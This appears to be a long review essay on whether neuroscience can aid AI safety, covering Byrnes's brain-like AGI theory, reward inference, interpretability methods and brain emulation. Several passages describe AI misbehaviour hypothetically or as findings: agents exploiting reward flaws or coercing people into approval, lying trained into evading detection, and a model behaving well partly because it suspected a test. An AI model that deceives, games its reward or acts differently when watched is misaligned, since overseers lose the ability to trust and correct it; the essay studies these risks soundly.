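Marblestone reviews findings that fit the theory. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That makes sense if those areas contain many separate innate rules while the cortex repeats one general design. Catherine Dulac's lab identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company, and David Anderson's lab found others that regulate mating. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron,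 which send signals to different compartments of the area where flies learn associations, so even a fly seems to have many separate training signals.

These findings show that mice have innate circuits for social behaviour, but not that the human sense of justice develops from similar ones. They would also fit a theory in which the cortex has its own innate social machinery. Marblestone says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated. He thinks testing it would require very large brain-mapping projects and probably take more than a few years.

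### Can researchers read the reward from dopamine?

Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers know a good deal about how the brain learns from reward but much less about what it finds rewarding. It would help if they could work out what the brain finds rewarding from how it learns.

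A reinforcement learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from its present situation onward. Later rewards count for less, and the learner multiplies them by a factor g, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. After every step it computes a reward prediction error:

d = r + g V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received. The learner raises V(now) if things went better than expected (a positive d) and lowers it if they went worse (a negative d). Many dopamine neurons behave much like d, firing more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected reward fails to arrive.

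Mineault and colleagues suggest using this formula in reverse. If researchers measure d and know V, they can solve for r. With d = 1.4, g = 0.9, V(now) = 5 and V(next) = 6, the reward is 1.4 − 5.4 + 5 = 1.0.

But many combinations of r and V give the same d. Take any quantity F that depends on the animal's situation. Add F to V everywhere, and add F(now) − g F(next) to r. The added terms cancel in the formula, so d doesn't change. If F is 2 now and 1 next, the two accounts look like this:

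| | r | V(now) | V(next) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without F | 1.0 | 5 | 6 | 1.4 |
| With F | 2.1 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 |

A recording of d can't show which account is right. The animal's choices can't either, as long as it keeps discounting at the same rate. This is because the extra rewards cancel out over a long series of steps, except for the F of the starting situation, which no later choice can change.

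The difference is harmless for the animal, but it may not be in an AI system that gives the future more weight. Suppose an engineer installs the second reward in a machine with g = 0.99. The extra terms no longer cancel, and each later situation adds 0.09 times its F, before discounting. If F were high wherever the animal controlled a lot of territory, the machine would seek territory for its own sake, although the animal never did.

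Real dopamine signals are also more complicated than d. Mineault and colleagues warn that they differ between neurons, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. A related approach infers the brain's objectives by comparing its activity with that of networks trained on different tasks, but it runs into the problem of flat Brain-Scores.

### What brains actually reward

In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward is a single number that depends in a fixed way on the outside world. Mineault and colleagues list several ways the brain's reward differs. The brain computes it internally, even when an experimenter gives the subject juice. It has separate components for food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and more. It also changes with age and social setting, so even one person has no single, permanent reward function.

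Many of the components also satiate. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being rewarding once they've drunk enough. Food never satiates completely, perhaps because the body can store fat but can't store much water. One group of researchers speculates that the brain handles money through the same pathways as food, which might help explain why people rarely feel they have enough money.

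Mineault and colleagues see satiation as a possible safeguard. In the paper clip story, an agent whose drive satiated would get less and less reward from each additional paper clip and might stop before it did any damage. Whether this worked would depend on the agent's other goals, though. An agent with enough paper clips today could still gather resources to make sure it never ran short.

Researchers have studied food reward closely, partly to treat obesity, but they still know little about the rewards behind affection, social recognition and parental care, which matter most for giving AI good values. Most human studies use simple gambling tasks that isolate one mechanism and reveal little about what people want in daily life.

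Birdsong is the best-understood case of a complex internal reward. A young songbird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note sounds better than expected and fall quiet when it sounds worse, with a precision of milliseconds. The brain areas that learned the tutor's song compute this evaluation and pass it to reinforcement learning circuits that evolved much earlier. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses the error signals and it performs what it has learned.

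This is good evidence that something an animal has learned can determine its reward, which is one thing Byrnes's theory requires. Birdsong is less encouraging as a model for studying human values. Researchers can record the tutor's song and compare it with the pupil's, note by note, but they can't record kindness in the same way. The instinct also makes the bird copy whatever song it hears, so the quality of its song depends on the tutor.

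### Learning values by watching people

Another approach is to infer rewards from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes a person's choices and searches for a reward function that would make them sensible.

There are always many reward functions that could explain a person's behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally sensible. The system must also assume something about how rational the person is. A chess player who keeps losing may be a weak player who wants to win or a skilled one who wants to lose. Mineault and colleagues add that current methods work only when there are few possible situations, and under assumptions that probably don't hold for people.

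They recommend combining the method with brain recordings, which few researchers have tried. The recordings could help with the chess player, whose dopamine neurons would presumably respond differently to checkmate depending on what he wanted. They would not resolve the uncertainty about F.

A system can also begin with better assumptions. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a household robot that knows a pet is nutritious but not what it means to the family. If the robot has to learn this by trial and error, it may kill the pet. Sarma and Hay suggest starting from values that people share with other mammals, such as attachment, playfulness and distress at loss. They divide human values into these mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. A system that began with the mammalian values could learn the rest from fewer examples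 and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) develops this point.

This is a sensible starting guess for a learner, and mistakes in it matter little because later evidence can correct them. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) proposes a somewhat different division and notes that others are possible. But mammals are also territorial and aggressive, and many of the values people most want an AI system to have, such as fairness to strangers, may come more from culture. Sarma and Hay think such values might develop in an AI system by themselves, "though not necessarily".

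In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues also propose training AI agents through stages that loosely follow evolution, from movement and basic senses through predators and prey to cooperation and tool use. Each generation would pass on a compressed version of what it learned, much as a genome of about a gigabyte specifies a far more complicated brain. They use a toy calculation to show why stages could help. Finding the one solution among 20 yes-or-no choices can take about a million attempts, but four known waypoints split the search into five parts of 16 attempts each, or 80 in all. They also argue that dogs get on with people because the two species share social circuits, and they expect the social stages to make agents easier to align in a similar way, which they call "AI domestication". This argument is much less convincing, because wolves have nearly the same circuits as dogs, and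 Byrnes notes that attempts to raise wolves or chimpanzees in loving families often end in terrible injuries. Dogs are safe largely because people bred them for it over many generations. The stage with predators and prey might also teach agents to deceive.

### Does the cortex really learn from scratch?

Many researchers reject the two-part division. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes himself lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among them, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and others who build probabilistic models of thought. They hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules, perhaps including some for social life. Modellers such as Randall O'Reilly, who has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, side with Byrnes.

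The division will also remind some neuroscientists of the "triune brain", a popular theory of the 1960s and 1970s in which a reptilian core lies under newer, cleverer layers. Byrnes agrees that this theory is wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers. In his version, neither subsystem is older than the other, and both have grown more complex over time.

Byrnes gives several reasons for tracing even the desire for justice to the steering subsystem. MuZero, a game-playing program that succeeded AlphaZero, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start pursuing justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as others control aggression. Byrnes also appeals to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. By this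 reasoning, a cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would gain many facts but no desires.

The MuZero argument shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that it needs a social one. People might learn to be kind because kindness gets them food and protection. Byrnes responds by pointing to the desire for admiration. Small children crave it before it does them any practical good, and he would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admires him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for him. That makes an innate drive plausible, though people can also keep habits they learned early after those habits stop being useful.

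If the critics are right, the research programme could continue, but it would become much bigger. Byrnes hopes to find relatively simple circuits in less than a tenth of the brain. If the cortex also contains innate social machinery, researchers would have to search the rest of the brain too. Byrnes concedes that his symbol grounding problem might have no solution, in which case he would have to give up the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

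### Does any of this apply to language models?

Language models learn much of their behaviour by predicting human text, and developers then shape that behaviour with feedback. Marblestone accepts that if such models are enough to reach general intelligence, Byrnes's picture of the brain would contribute little to AI safety.

Byrnes has long expected AI developers to return to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement and never stop learning. In January 2026 he argued that language models were nowhere near able to found a company and grow it over years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. His forecast is uncertain, and language models have improved a great deal since he made it.

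His other reply doesn't depend on that forecast. He argues that language models mostly follow instructions sensibly because they learned by imitating people, and that this benefit won't carry over to systems that get their abilities from reinforcement learning. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion to the 2025 talk, he says his warnings apply equally to future language models if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning. Developers already use it to train language models, as one commenter on the talk points out. The commenter adds that the reward often comes from a second model that interprets a written set of principles. The relevance of Byrnes's work therefore depends on how much of a system's ability comes from reinforcement learning.

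Byrnes worries that penalising an AI system for lying may teach it to avoid getting caught, because training can only penalise the lies that someone or something detects. He calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible actions and their results, and he thinks nearly all rewards in current AI research are of this kind.

Human social rewards seem to work differently, because a thought can be enough to trigger them. People feel proud or ashamed when they imagine how a friend would see them, so they may behave decently when nobody is watching. An engineer could try to imitate this by basing part of the reward on a network's internal activity, much as Thought Assessors read the cortex. This is probably the theory's easiest idea to use in language models, since it doesn't require a map of the hypothalamus. But a network trained on such a reading may learn to think in ways that the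 reading misses.

The 2026 revision of Byrnes's series adds reward function design as an eighth research programme and gives it four stars out of five. The field already has a few ideas, including curiosity rewards and inverse reinforcement learning, and Byrnes would like to see dozens more. He hopes the programme will connect with the study of human social instincts, because AI researchers lack the theory to explain why those instincts work as well as they do.

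### Would human drives stay benign in a more powerful agent?

Even a good copy of human instincts would run in unusual conditions. An AGI probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might simulate ten times as many neurons as a person has. Researchers might also understand only part of the circuitry behind those instincts. Byrnes doubts that greater intelligence would make up for these problems. For example, he considers both the mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley brilliant, but only Noether good.

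The desire to be liked makes most people more considerate, partly because they have no easier way to win approval. A far more capable agent might be able to manipulate people into admiring it, or keep them from hearing anything bad about it. Byrnes gives an example of the general danger, in which a system rewarded partly by human feedback kidnaps people's families to force them to approve. If training keeps adjusting an agent's desires to fit its reward, the agent will end up exploiting every flaw in that reward, but if training stops early, the agent keeps whatever desires it had at the time, which may fail in new situations. Byrnes has no solution to this dilemma.

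Byrnes also does not think a good upbringing would be enough. A child responds to loving parents because of its innate drives, so the same parenting would not work on a system without those drives. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after leaving its training environment, as adults do after leaving home. Byrnes still thinks early experience is worth studying, because an AGI might take irreversible actions or modify its own code before later experience could correct it.

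An AGI won't resemble people in every respect, so safety researchers can't simply expect it to behave like them. They would need to know in detail how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and Byrnes concedes that the textbook on this has yet to be written. He is still more optimistic about copying social instincts than about controlling an AGI's goals directly, because people show that such instincts can produce altruism, while there is no example of a controlled AGI. He recommends pursuing both, with the instincts as protection in case the controls fail.

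Competition could undo even a successful design. Byrnes expects developers to face pressure to replace generous AGIs with selfish and ruthless ones, much as they would face pressure to loosen controls that slow an AGI down.

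## Has neuroscience helped people understand what happens inside AI models?

Developers will want to check what a system has learned from whatever reward they choose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and activity to work out which internal computations produce its behaviour. Mineault and colleagues see two uses for this in safety. Auditors could discover a dangerous tendency that no behavioural test had triggered, or tell whether a false answer comes from ignorance or deception. Engineers could then correct the fault by suppressing or editing the parts of the network responsible.

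Proponents can claim past success more easily for this proposal than for the others. Leading interpretability researchers have called their field the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks", and most of its main tools have a counterpart in brain research.

| Question | Method for brains | Method for artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| What does one neuron respond to? | Tuning curves, preferred stimuli | The same, applied to units |
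| What goes wrong without it? | Lesions, silencing neurons with light | Ablation (switching units off) |
| What happens if someone activates it? | Electrical or light stimulation | Steering (adding to the network's activity) |
| What information does an area hold? | Pattern analysis of brain scans | Linear probes (simple classifiers that read the activity) |
| How do the parts connect? | Connectomics | Circuit analysis |
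| What simpler parts make up the activity? | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders |

Similarity between methods is only weak evidence that AI researchers borrowed from neuroscience, though. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls linear probes "essentially equivalent" to an established method for analysing brain scans, but two fields with the same problem may invent the same tool independently. The history of particular methods is better evidence of what neuroscience contributed.

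### From the visual cortex to curve detectors

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in a cat's visual cortex that fire most for an edge at one angle and less as the edge turns away from it. A graph of a neuron's response against the angle is called its tuning curve, and the picture that makes the neuron fire most is called its preferred stimulus. Neuroscientists later used more complicated shapes to study the visual area V4, where many neurons respond to curved outlines.

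Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, studied the units of an image-recognition network the way an electrophysiologist studies neurons. They showed the network simple shapes from their group's earlier work on V4, and found many units that responded to a particular curvature wherever it appeared in the picture.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, went much further with ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, another image-recognition network. They ran several kinds of test:

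1. Starting from random noise, they adjusted a picture to raise a unit's response as far as possible. They always got curves, which suggests that the unit responds to curves themselves and not to something that often appears beside them.
2. For one unit, a researcher sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. The strongest responses went with curves at the unit's preferred angle.
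3. They drew artificial curves and varied the angle and curvature in small steps, a technique they took from experiments on curve-detecting neurons in brains. Some drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.
4. They rotated pictures and plotted tuning curves. Each unit preferred its own range of angles, and together the units covered almost the full circle.

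*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a curve-detecting algorithm that the researchers read off a neural network's weights. To check their explanation, they wrote a new set of weights by hand and showed that the hand-written units responded to curves much as the originals did. Nobody can check an explanation of V4, a visual area in the monkey brain, by rebuilding it this way.

Neuroscience clearly helped with the drawings and the tuning curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of other units in the same network, also calls tuning curves a standard neuroscience method that proved very helpful. But the most convincing test was the reconstruction, which required the network's weights. Cammarata and colleagues also spent months on the curve detectors, which they had expected to understand in a week, though they say the basic function of a group of units is usually apparent at a glance.

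### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Many units are harder to describe than curve detectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Mineault and colleagues report estimates ranging from 0 to 35 percent for the share of language model units that have a single clear meaning.

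One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. This can work if only a few concepts are active at a time. To interpret the network, researchers then have to separate the concepts from the mixed activity of the units.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field had worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when they asked why neurons in V1 respond most strongly to edges. They used a method called sparse coding, training a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs from a set of basic patterns, with as few patterns as possible for each patch. The model learned mostly short edges at various angles, much like those that V1 neurons respond to, although it was given no brain data.

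A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a network's activity. Bricken and colleagues used one on a small language model with a layer of 512 units:

1. They ran the language model on a large amount of text and recorded the layer's activity as lists of 512 numbers. They collected 8 billion of these lists. Call one of them x.
2. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, computes 4,096 feature strengths from x. It subtracts an offset b, multiplies by a table of weights W, adds further offsets c, and replaces every negative result with zero: f = max(0, W(x − b) + c).
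3. Each feature has a direction, a fixed pattern across the 512 units. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction d by its feature's strength and adds everything up to rebuild the activity: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, with weight λ. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature, label it, and change its strength to see what the model does.

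A layer with two units shows why the penalty favours explanations with fewer features. Suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity perfectly with the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, or with the third alone at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.7 and the second a loss of 0.5, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate strengths, because the loss is lowest when the third feature is at 4.95 rather than 5. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

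Olshausen and Field's loss also combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Their method searched for the best strengths for each picture, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one pass. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the older search methods but chose the autoencoder because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model couldn't use.

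Researchers soon applied the technique to much larger models. In 2024 Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues work, briefly released a version of its Claude model with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified, and the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. Mineault and colleagues suggest using the same kind of control to suppress flattery or dangerous instructions.

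They also recommend building networks that are sparse from the start, so that people can read the units directly. Bricken and colleagues had tried this and concluded that it doesn't work for language models. Suppose a model has one unit, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the unit turns on only for the first context, the model predicts that word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit turns on for the first two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it pushes the unit toward having two meanings, even without superposition.

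### Problems that only neuroscientists have

Neuroscientists developed many of their methods to cope with poor data. In spike-triggered averaging, for instance, they show an animal images of random noise and average the ones that came just before a neuron fired, which gives an estimate of what the neuron responds to. This takes many trials because a neuron's response to the same image varies. In an artificial network, a researcher can calculate exactly how each input affects a unit.

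*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Cammarata's co-authors, lists other advantages of artificial networks:

- Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same units later.
- They have the strength of every connection, whereas a connectome may show only which neurons connect.
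- They can switch off any unit or edit any weight.
- Laboratories around the world can study identical copies of one network, whereas every animal's brain is different.
- Image networks reuse the same weights across the picture. Human V1 has about 150 million neurons, but the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study one by one.

Some powerful neuroscience methods also don't fit current models. Many brain circuits feed their output back into themselves, so neuroscientists analyse them as dynamical systems, studying which states the activity settles into and what moves it between them. The transformer, the design behind most language models, has no natural equivalent of these states. Mineault and colleagues suggest applying these methods to state-space models, an alternative design that has one.

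Brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks in one respect, because they are more modular and neurons that respond to similar things often sit close together. Artificial networks seem to pack their concepts more densely.

### Tests on systems people already understand

Even with perfect data, a method may fail to explain anything. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had mapped all 3,510 of its transistors from microscope photographs, so the chip could be simulated exactly as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers also know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the answers.

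"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes lesion experiments on a simulated chip running three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. Transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game, but a careless researcher might conclude from these results that some were Donkey Kong transistors.

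Tuning curves were just as misleading, because some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed without directly helping to set it. A method for inferring which regions influence one another found some real connections but missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, affects the registers. Another method reduced the chip's whole activity to six patterns. Some of these matched its clock and its signal for reading and writing memory, but they explained little about how the chip processes information.

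Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods found interesting structure in the chip but did not reveal how it computes. They accept that a brain is not a processor, but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. Their results should also worry AI researchers, who use lesions and tuning curves too. Removing a unit from a model may disrupt only one of the behaviors tested even if the unit has a more general function, as with the transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong from running.

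A trained network is a fairer test of neuroscience methods than a chip because it is more like a brain. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes trying each method on many networks and grading the results. From lowest to highest, the grades are for results that nobody can interpret, results that offer some intuition, results that suggest a definite experiment, and results that such an experiment confirms. For example, if a method seems to identify the activity that represents visual noise in a network that reads digits, researchers can delete that activity and see whether the network reads noisy digits better.

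Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because researchers who already understand a system may steer a method towards the answer they expect. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), which she wrote with the computer scientist David Bau, argues more broadly that artificial networks would provide a "much-needed test" of neuroscience's tools.

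Some methods have already done badly. Lindsay cites several studies in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In one of her own experiments, described in The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, units that fired only for certain objects had no role in the network's overall ability to recognise objects. She also cites evidence that representational similarity analysis can pick up differences between networks that are unrelated to what the networks compute.

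Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the kind of comparison that Brain-Score relies on. They replaced the brain with artificial networks of known design and checked whether the scores identified the right design. The scores varied widely and depended heavily on factors other than the design, such as the choice of pictures.

The evidence for curve detectors is stronger because Cammarata and colleagues examined the network's weights as well as its neurons' tuning. This requires access to every weight, which researchers don't have in brains, so the best evidence for a neuroscience method tends to come from artificial networks.

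### How useful is interpretability so far?

*Understanding Large Language Models* concludes that the field "still lags far behind its aspirations". Current methods typically explain only a few abilities, prompts or units at a time. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that researchers don't share a formal definition of the mechanistic description they are looking for.

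Sparse autoencoders have disappointed on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared them with ordinary probes at detecting concepts in a language model's activity, including when labels were scarce or wrong. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. A month later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give autoencoders lower priority. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a few extremely large values in a model's activity can also distort autoencoders' results.

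These comparisons favour probes in one way. To train a probe, somebody has to decide what to look for and collect labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder can find a concept that nobody thought of, which an auditor looking for hidden problems would want. This ability is harder to measure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory.

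AI companies have begun to use interpretability in safety assessments. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found internal patterns related to the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model misbehave more often in certain scenarios, so its good behaviour there depended partly on that suspicion. Asking the model whether it suspected a test would have been less reliable.

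In 2026 Anthropic researchers also found patterns in a model that correspond to emotion concepts such as calm and anger. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's blog post, explains that engineers can turn these patterns up or down to change the model's behavior, for example to make it flatter users less. The patterns follow the emotion relevant to the current passage, and the researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state. Both studies adjusted patterns in this way, which is called steering and is the counterpart of stimulating neurons, but neither needed new knowledge about brains.

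### Would AI researchers have found these methods anyway?

Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the insights neuroscience can offer. They still see some opportunities, including methods from connectomics and the analysis of dynamical systems.

Neuroscience may currently be more useful to AI researchers as a source of warnings than as a source of tools. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws on research into the side effects of manipulating brain circuits and the limits of decoding brain activity. When neuroscientists silence one brain area, they may also disrupt another that depends on its input, and then wrongly attribute the second area's function to the first. AI researchers can make the same mistake when they ablate units in a model. Similarly, a probe may decode information that the model never uses.

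It is hard to say how much more slowly interpretability would have progressed without neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Trading places* calls the connection between the two fields explicit, and Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of the work by Bricken and colleagues, lists neuroscience, machine learning and statistics among the fields it builds on. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) traces the field's history to earlier techniques for explaining a model's decisions, without mentioning neuroscience there. Olah wrote in his 2021 essay that he didn't know much about actual neuroscience. *Towards a unified interpretability* describes the two fields as "convergent evolution", with many methods in each still unknown in the other.

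Tuning curves are easy to reinvent, because anyone who wonders whether a unit detects curves will eventually show it curves at different angles. Neuroscience therefore probably saved Cammarata and colleagues some time, but not years.

Sparse coding is a better candidate for an idea that AI researchers got from neuroscience. Engineers had their own version, since splitting signals into a few basic patterns is a standard problem in signal processing. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab now apply one of that field's algorithms, K-SVD, to current AI models. But the engineers who developed such algorithms in the 2000s built partly on Olshausen and Field's work. Without neuroscience, AI researchers would probably still have developed something like a sparse autoencoder, though perhaps later.

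That earlier contribution is weak evidence for the value of new brain research. Olshausen and Field needed only photographs and a computer, and AI researchers could use their published idea decades later at no cost. Newer and more expensive brain recordings haven't yet led to a comparable method. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that despite a decade of major advances in recording, neuroscientists still lack a mechanistic theory of how the brain's computations produce intelligent behaviour.

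AI research may now help neuroscience more than neuroscience helps AI research. Mineault and colleagues call the transfer of methods from AI to neuroscience underexplored and expect it to benefit neuroscience. They suggest starting with digital twins. Lindsay told an AI workshop in 2023 that neuroscience would gain the most from merging the two fields. Katharina Dobs and colleagues, for example, trained a network to recognise both objects and foods and were surprised to find that separate parts of it specialised in food. Other teams have since found areas of the human brain that specialise in food.

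In 2026 Olah was still asking neuroscientists for help in a keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. He argued that brains and language models both have neurons, and that language models are easier to study. A neuroscientist who blogged about the talk wrote that it was received badly and that the audience applauded an openly hostile question. The neuroscientist thought that Olah's arguments were correct but that he had misjudged his audience, because many of the researchers most interested in intelligent systems had already left for AI, and those who remained mostly wanted to understand animals and brains.

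## Would an AI copied from a human brain be safe, and could one be built?

A straightforward copy of the human brain would reproduce people's faults along with their virtues, an objection that Mineault and colleagues raise against their own roadmap and accept. People wage war, favour their own family, party or race, and fall for manipulation. Copying an admirable person such as Gandhi would not solve the problem, because a copy that got some physical details wrong, or met different circumstances, might behave differently from the original, much as identical twins can lead different lives.

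One proposal is to copy only selected properties of the human brain, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want).

How well this works depends on the property. Researchers can train a vision network on recordings from a monkey without also copying the monkey's temperament. Theory of mind is harder to separate from harmful uses, since con artists depend on it too. According to Rao's report, participants in the 2024 Berkeley workshop warned that cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) could be dangerous without affective empathy (sharing the feeling). A partial copy could therefore be worse than a complete one. Byrnes concedes that some kind and cruel drives may be impossible to separate.

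Engineers also have to understand what produces a trait such as aggression before they can leave it out of a copy. Mineault and colleagues say this selective copying is easiest when researchers work with the brain's goals and algorithms. In a simulation built cell by cell, researchers would have to find the unwanted parts with interpretability tools and then remove them, an approach Mineault and colleagues call speculative. Whole brain emulation appeals to people partly because it doesn't require this understanding, but without it engineers would have to copy the brain's faults too.

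### The case for copying a whole mind

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why brain emulation might be safer than other routes to general AI. Mineault and colleagues find a weakness in each.

One reason an emulated person might be safe is that people have long experience of other people, so they should be able to predict the emulation, and it should understand them. But that experience is of people who think at ordinary speed. An emulation running a thousand times faster would live through a year in less than nine hours, and its human supervisors could hardly follow what it was doing, let alone why.

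Bostrom also expects an emulation to inherit human values, so nobody would have to write them down. But it would inherit aggression and the desire for power too. Even good values might not last. At the Berkeley workshop, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued that natural selection would act on emulations, because some would copy themselves more than others. Suppose two kinds start out equally common, and one doubles its numbers every month while the other grows by half. After a year, the faster kind makes up about 97 percent of the total, even if no individual's values change. Avramidou suggests shaping the environment so that emulations benefit from cooperating with people.

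The last reason is that emulation would arrive more slowly and visibly. It needs enormous investment in scanning and recording equipment, so governments could see it coming, whereas a single insight might suddenly speed up other kinds of AI. Mineault and colleagues reply that crude simulations might help researchers build better ones, which would give governments less warning. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that partial emulations would come first and give AI developers dangerous capabilities.

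Mineault and colleagues point out that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives. That is the right standard, but the alternatives have changed since 2014. People can already talk to language models, which learned from human writing, and mostly make themselves understood, so mutual understanding is less of an advantage for emulation than it was. If the copy is good enough, emulation still offers a system that behaves decently for the same internal reasons as a decent person.

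### Imitation from the top down

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. A true emulation of the writer would have the memory or report that it didn't.

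The roadmap's "embodied digital twins" are closer to simulations. Researchers would build one roughly like this:

1. They record an animal's brain activity and movements in varied, natural situations.
2. They train a network to predict the next moment of activity from the moments before, much as a language model predicts the next word.
3. They build a virtual body with joints, muscles and senses, and put it in a physics simulator.
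4. They connect the two, so that the network moves the body and the body's movements change what the network senses.
5. They train the whole system further on situations missing from the recordings.

Parts of the technology needed to copy a brain already exist. Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to move a realistic virtual rat the way real rats move. Activity inside the network closely resembled activity in the brain areas that control movement in real rats, even though the network had learned only to imitate the movements.

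It is hard to say when such a twin is good enough. One could require it to predict the animal's future state within some margin of error, but brains and bodies may be too chaotic for that. If an error doubles every second, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself in about 20 seconds. Mineault and colleagues compare this to weather and climate. Forecasters can say what a season next year will be like, but not what the weather will be on a particular day.

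In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed the embodied Turing test, which a virtual animal passes if observers can't tell it from a living one in the same virtual environment. A virtual beaver has to behave like a beaver, but it doesn't have to do what a particular beaver would do next. For safety, the test is most useful if it includes environments that the virtual animal never trained in.

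Limited data are another obstacle. Mineault and colleagues count about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in open archives. In one major archive, the ten largest single-neuron datasets contain more than 94 percent of the single-neuron recording time, mostly from zebrafish and mice. Nobody can record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron, so a twin would have to combine many partial recordings. This may be possible because neurons don't all vary independently. By one measure, a worm's brain activity has about 30 dimensions and a zebrafish's has hundreds. Estimates for mice run from 10,000 to a million, too wide a range to show how much recording would be enough.

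Even a digital twin that passed its tests might not be safe. Mineault and colleagues reason that only a small share of possible intelligent systems are compatible with people, and that using brain data and giving the system a body would each rule out some of the incompatible ones. They add that this premise needs careful examination. A constraint helps only if it rules out dangerous systems more often than safe ones. A virtual person who behaved as people typically do would sometimes lie.

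### How much wiring has anyone mapped?

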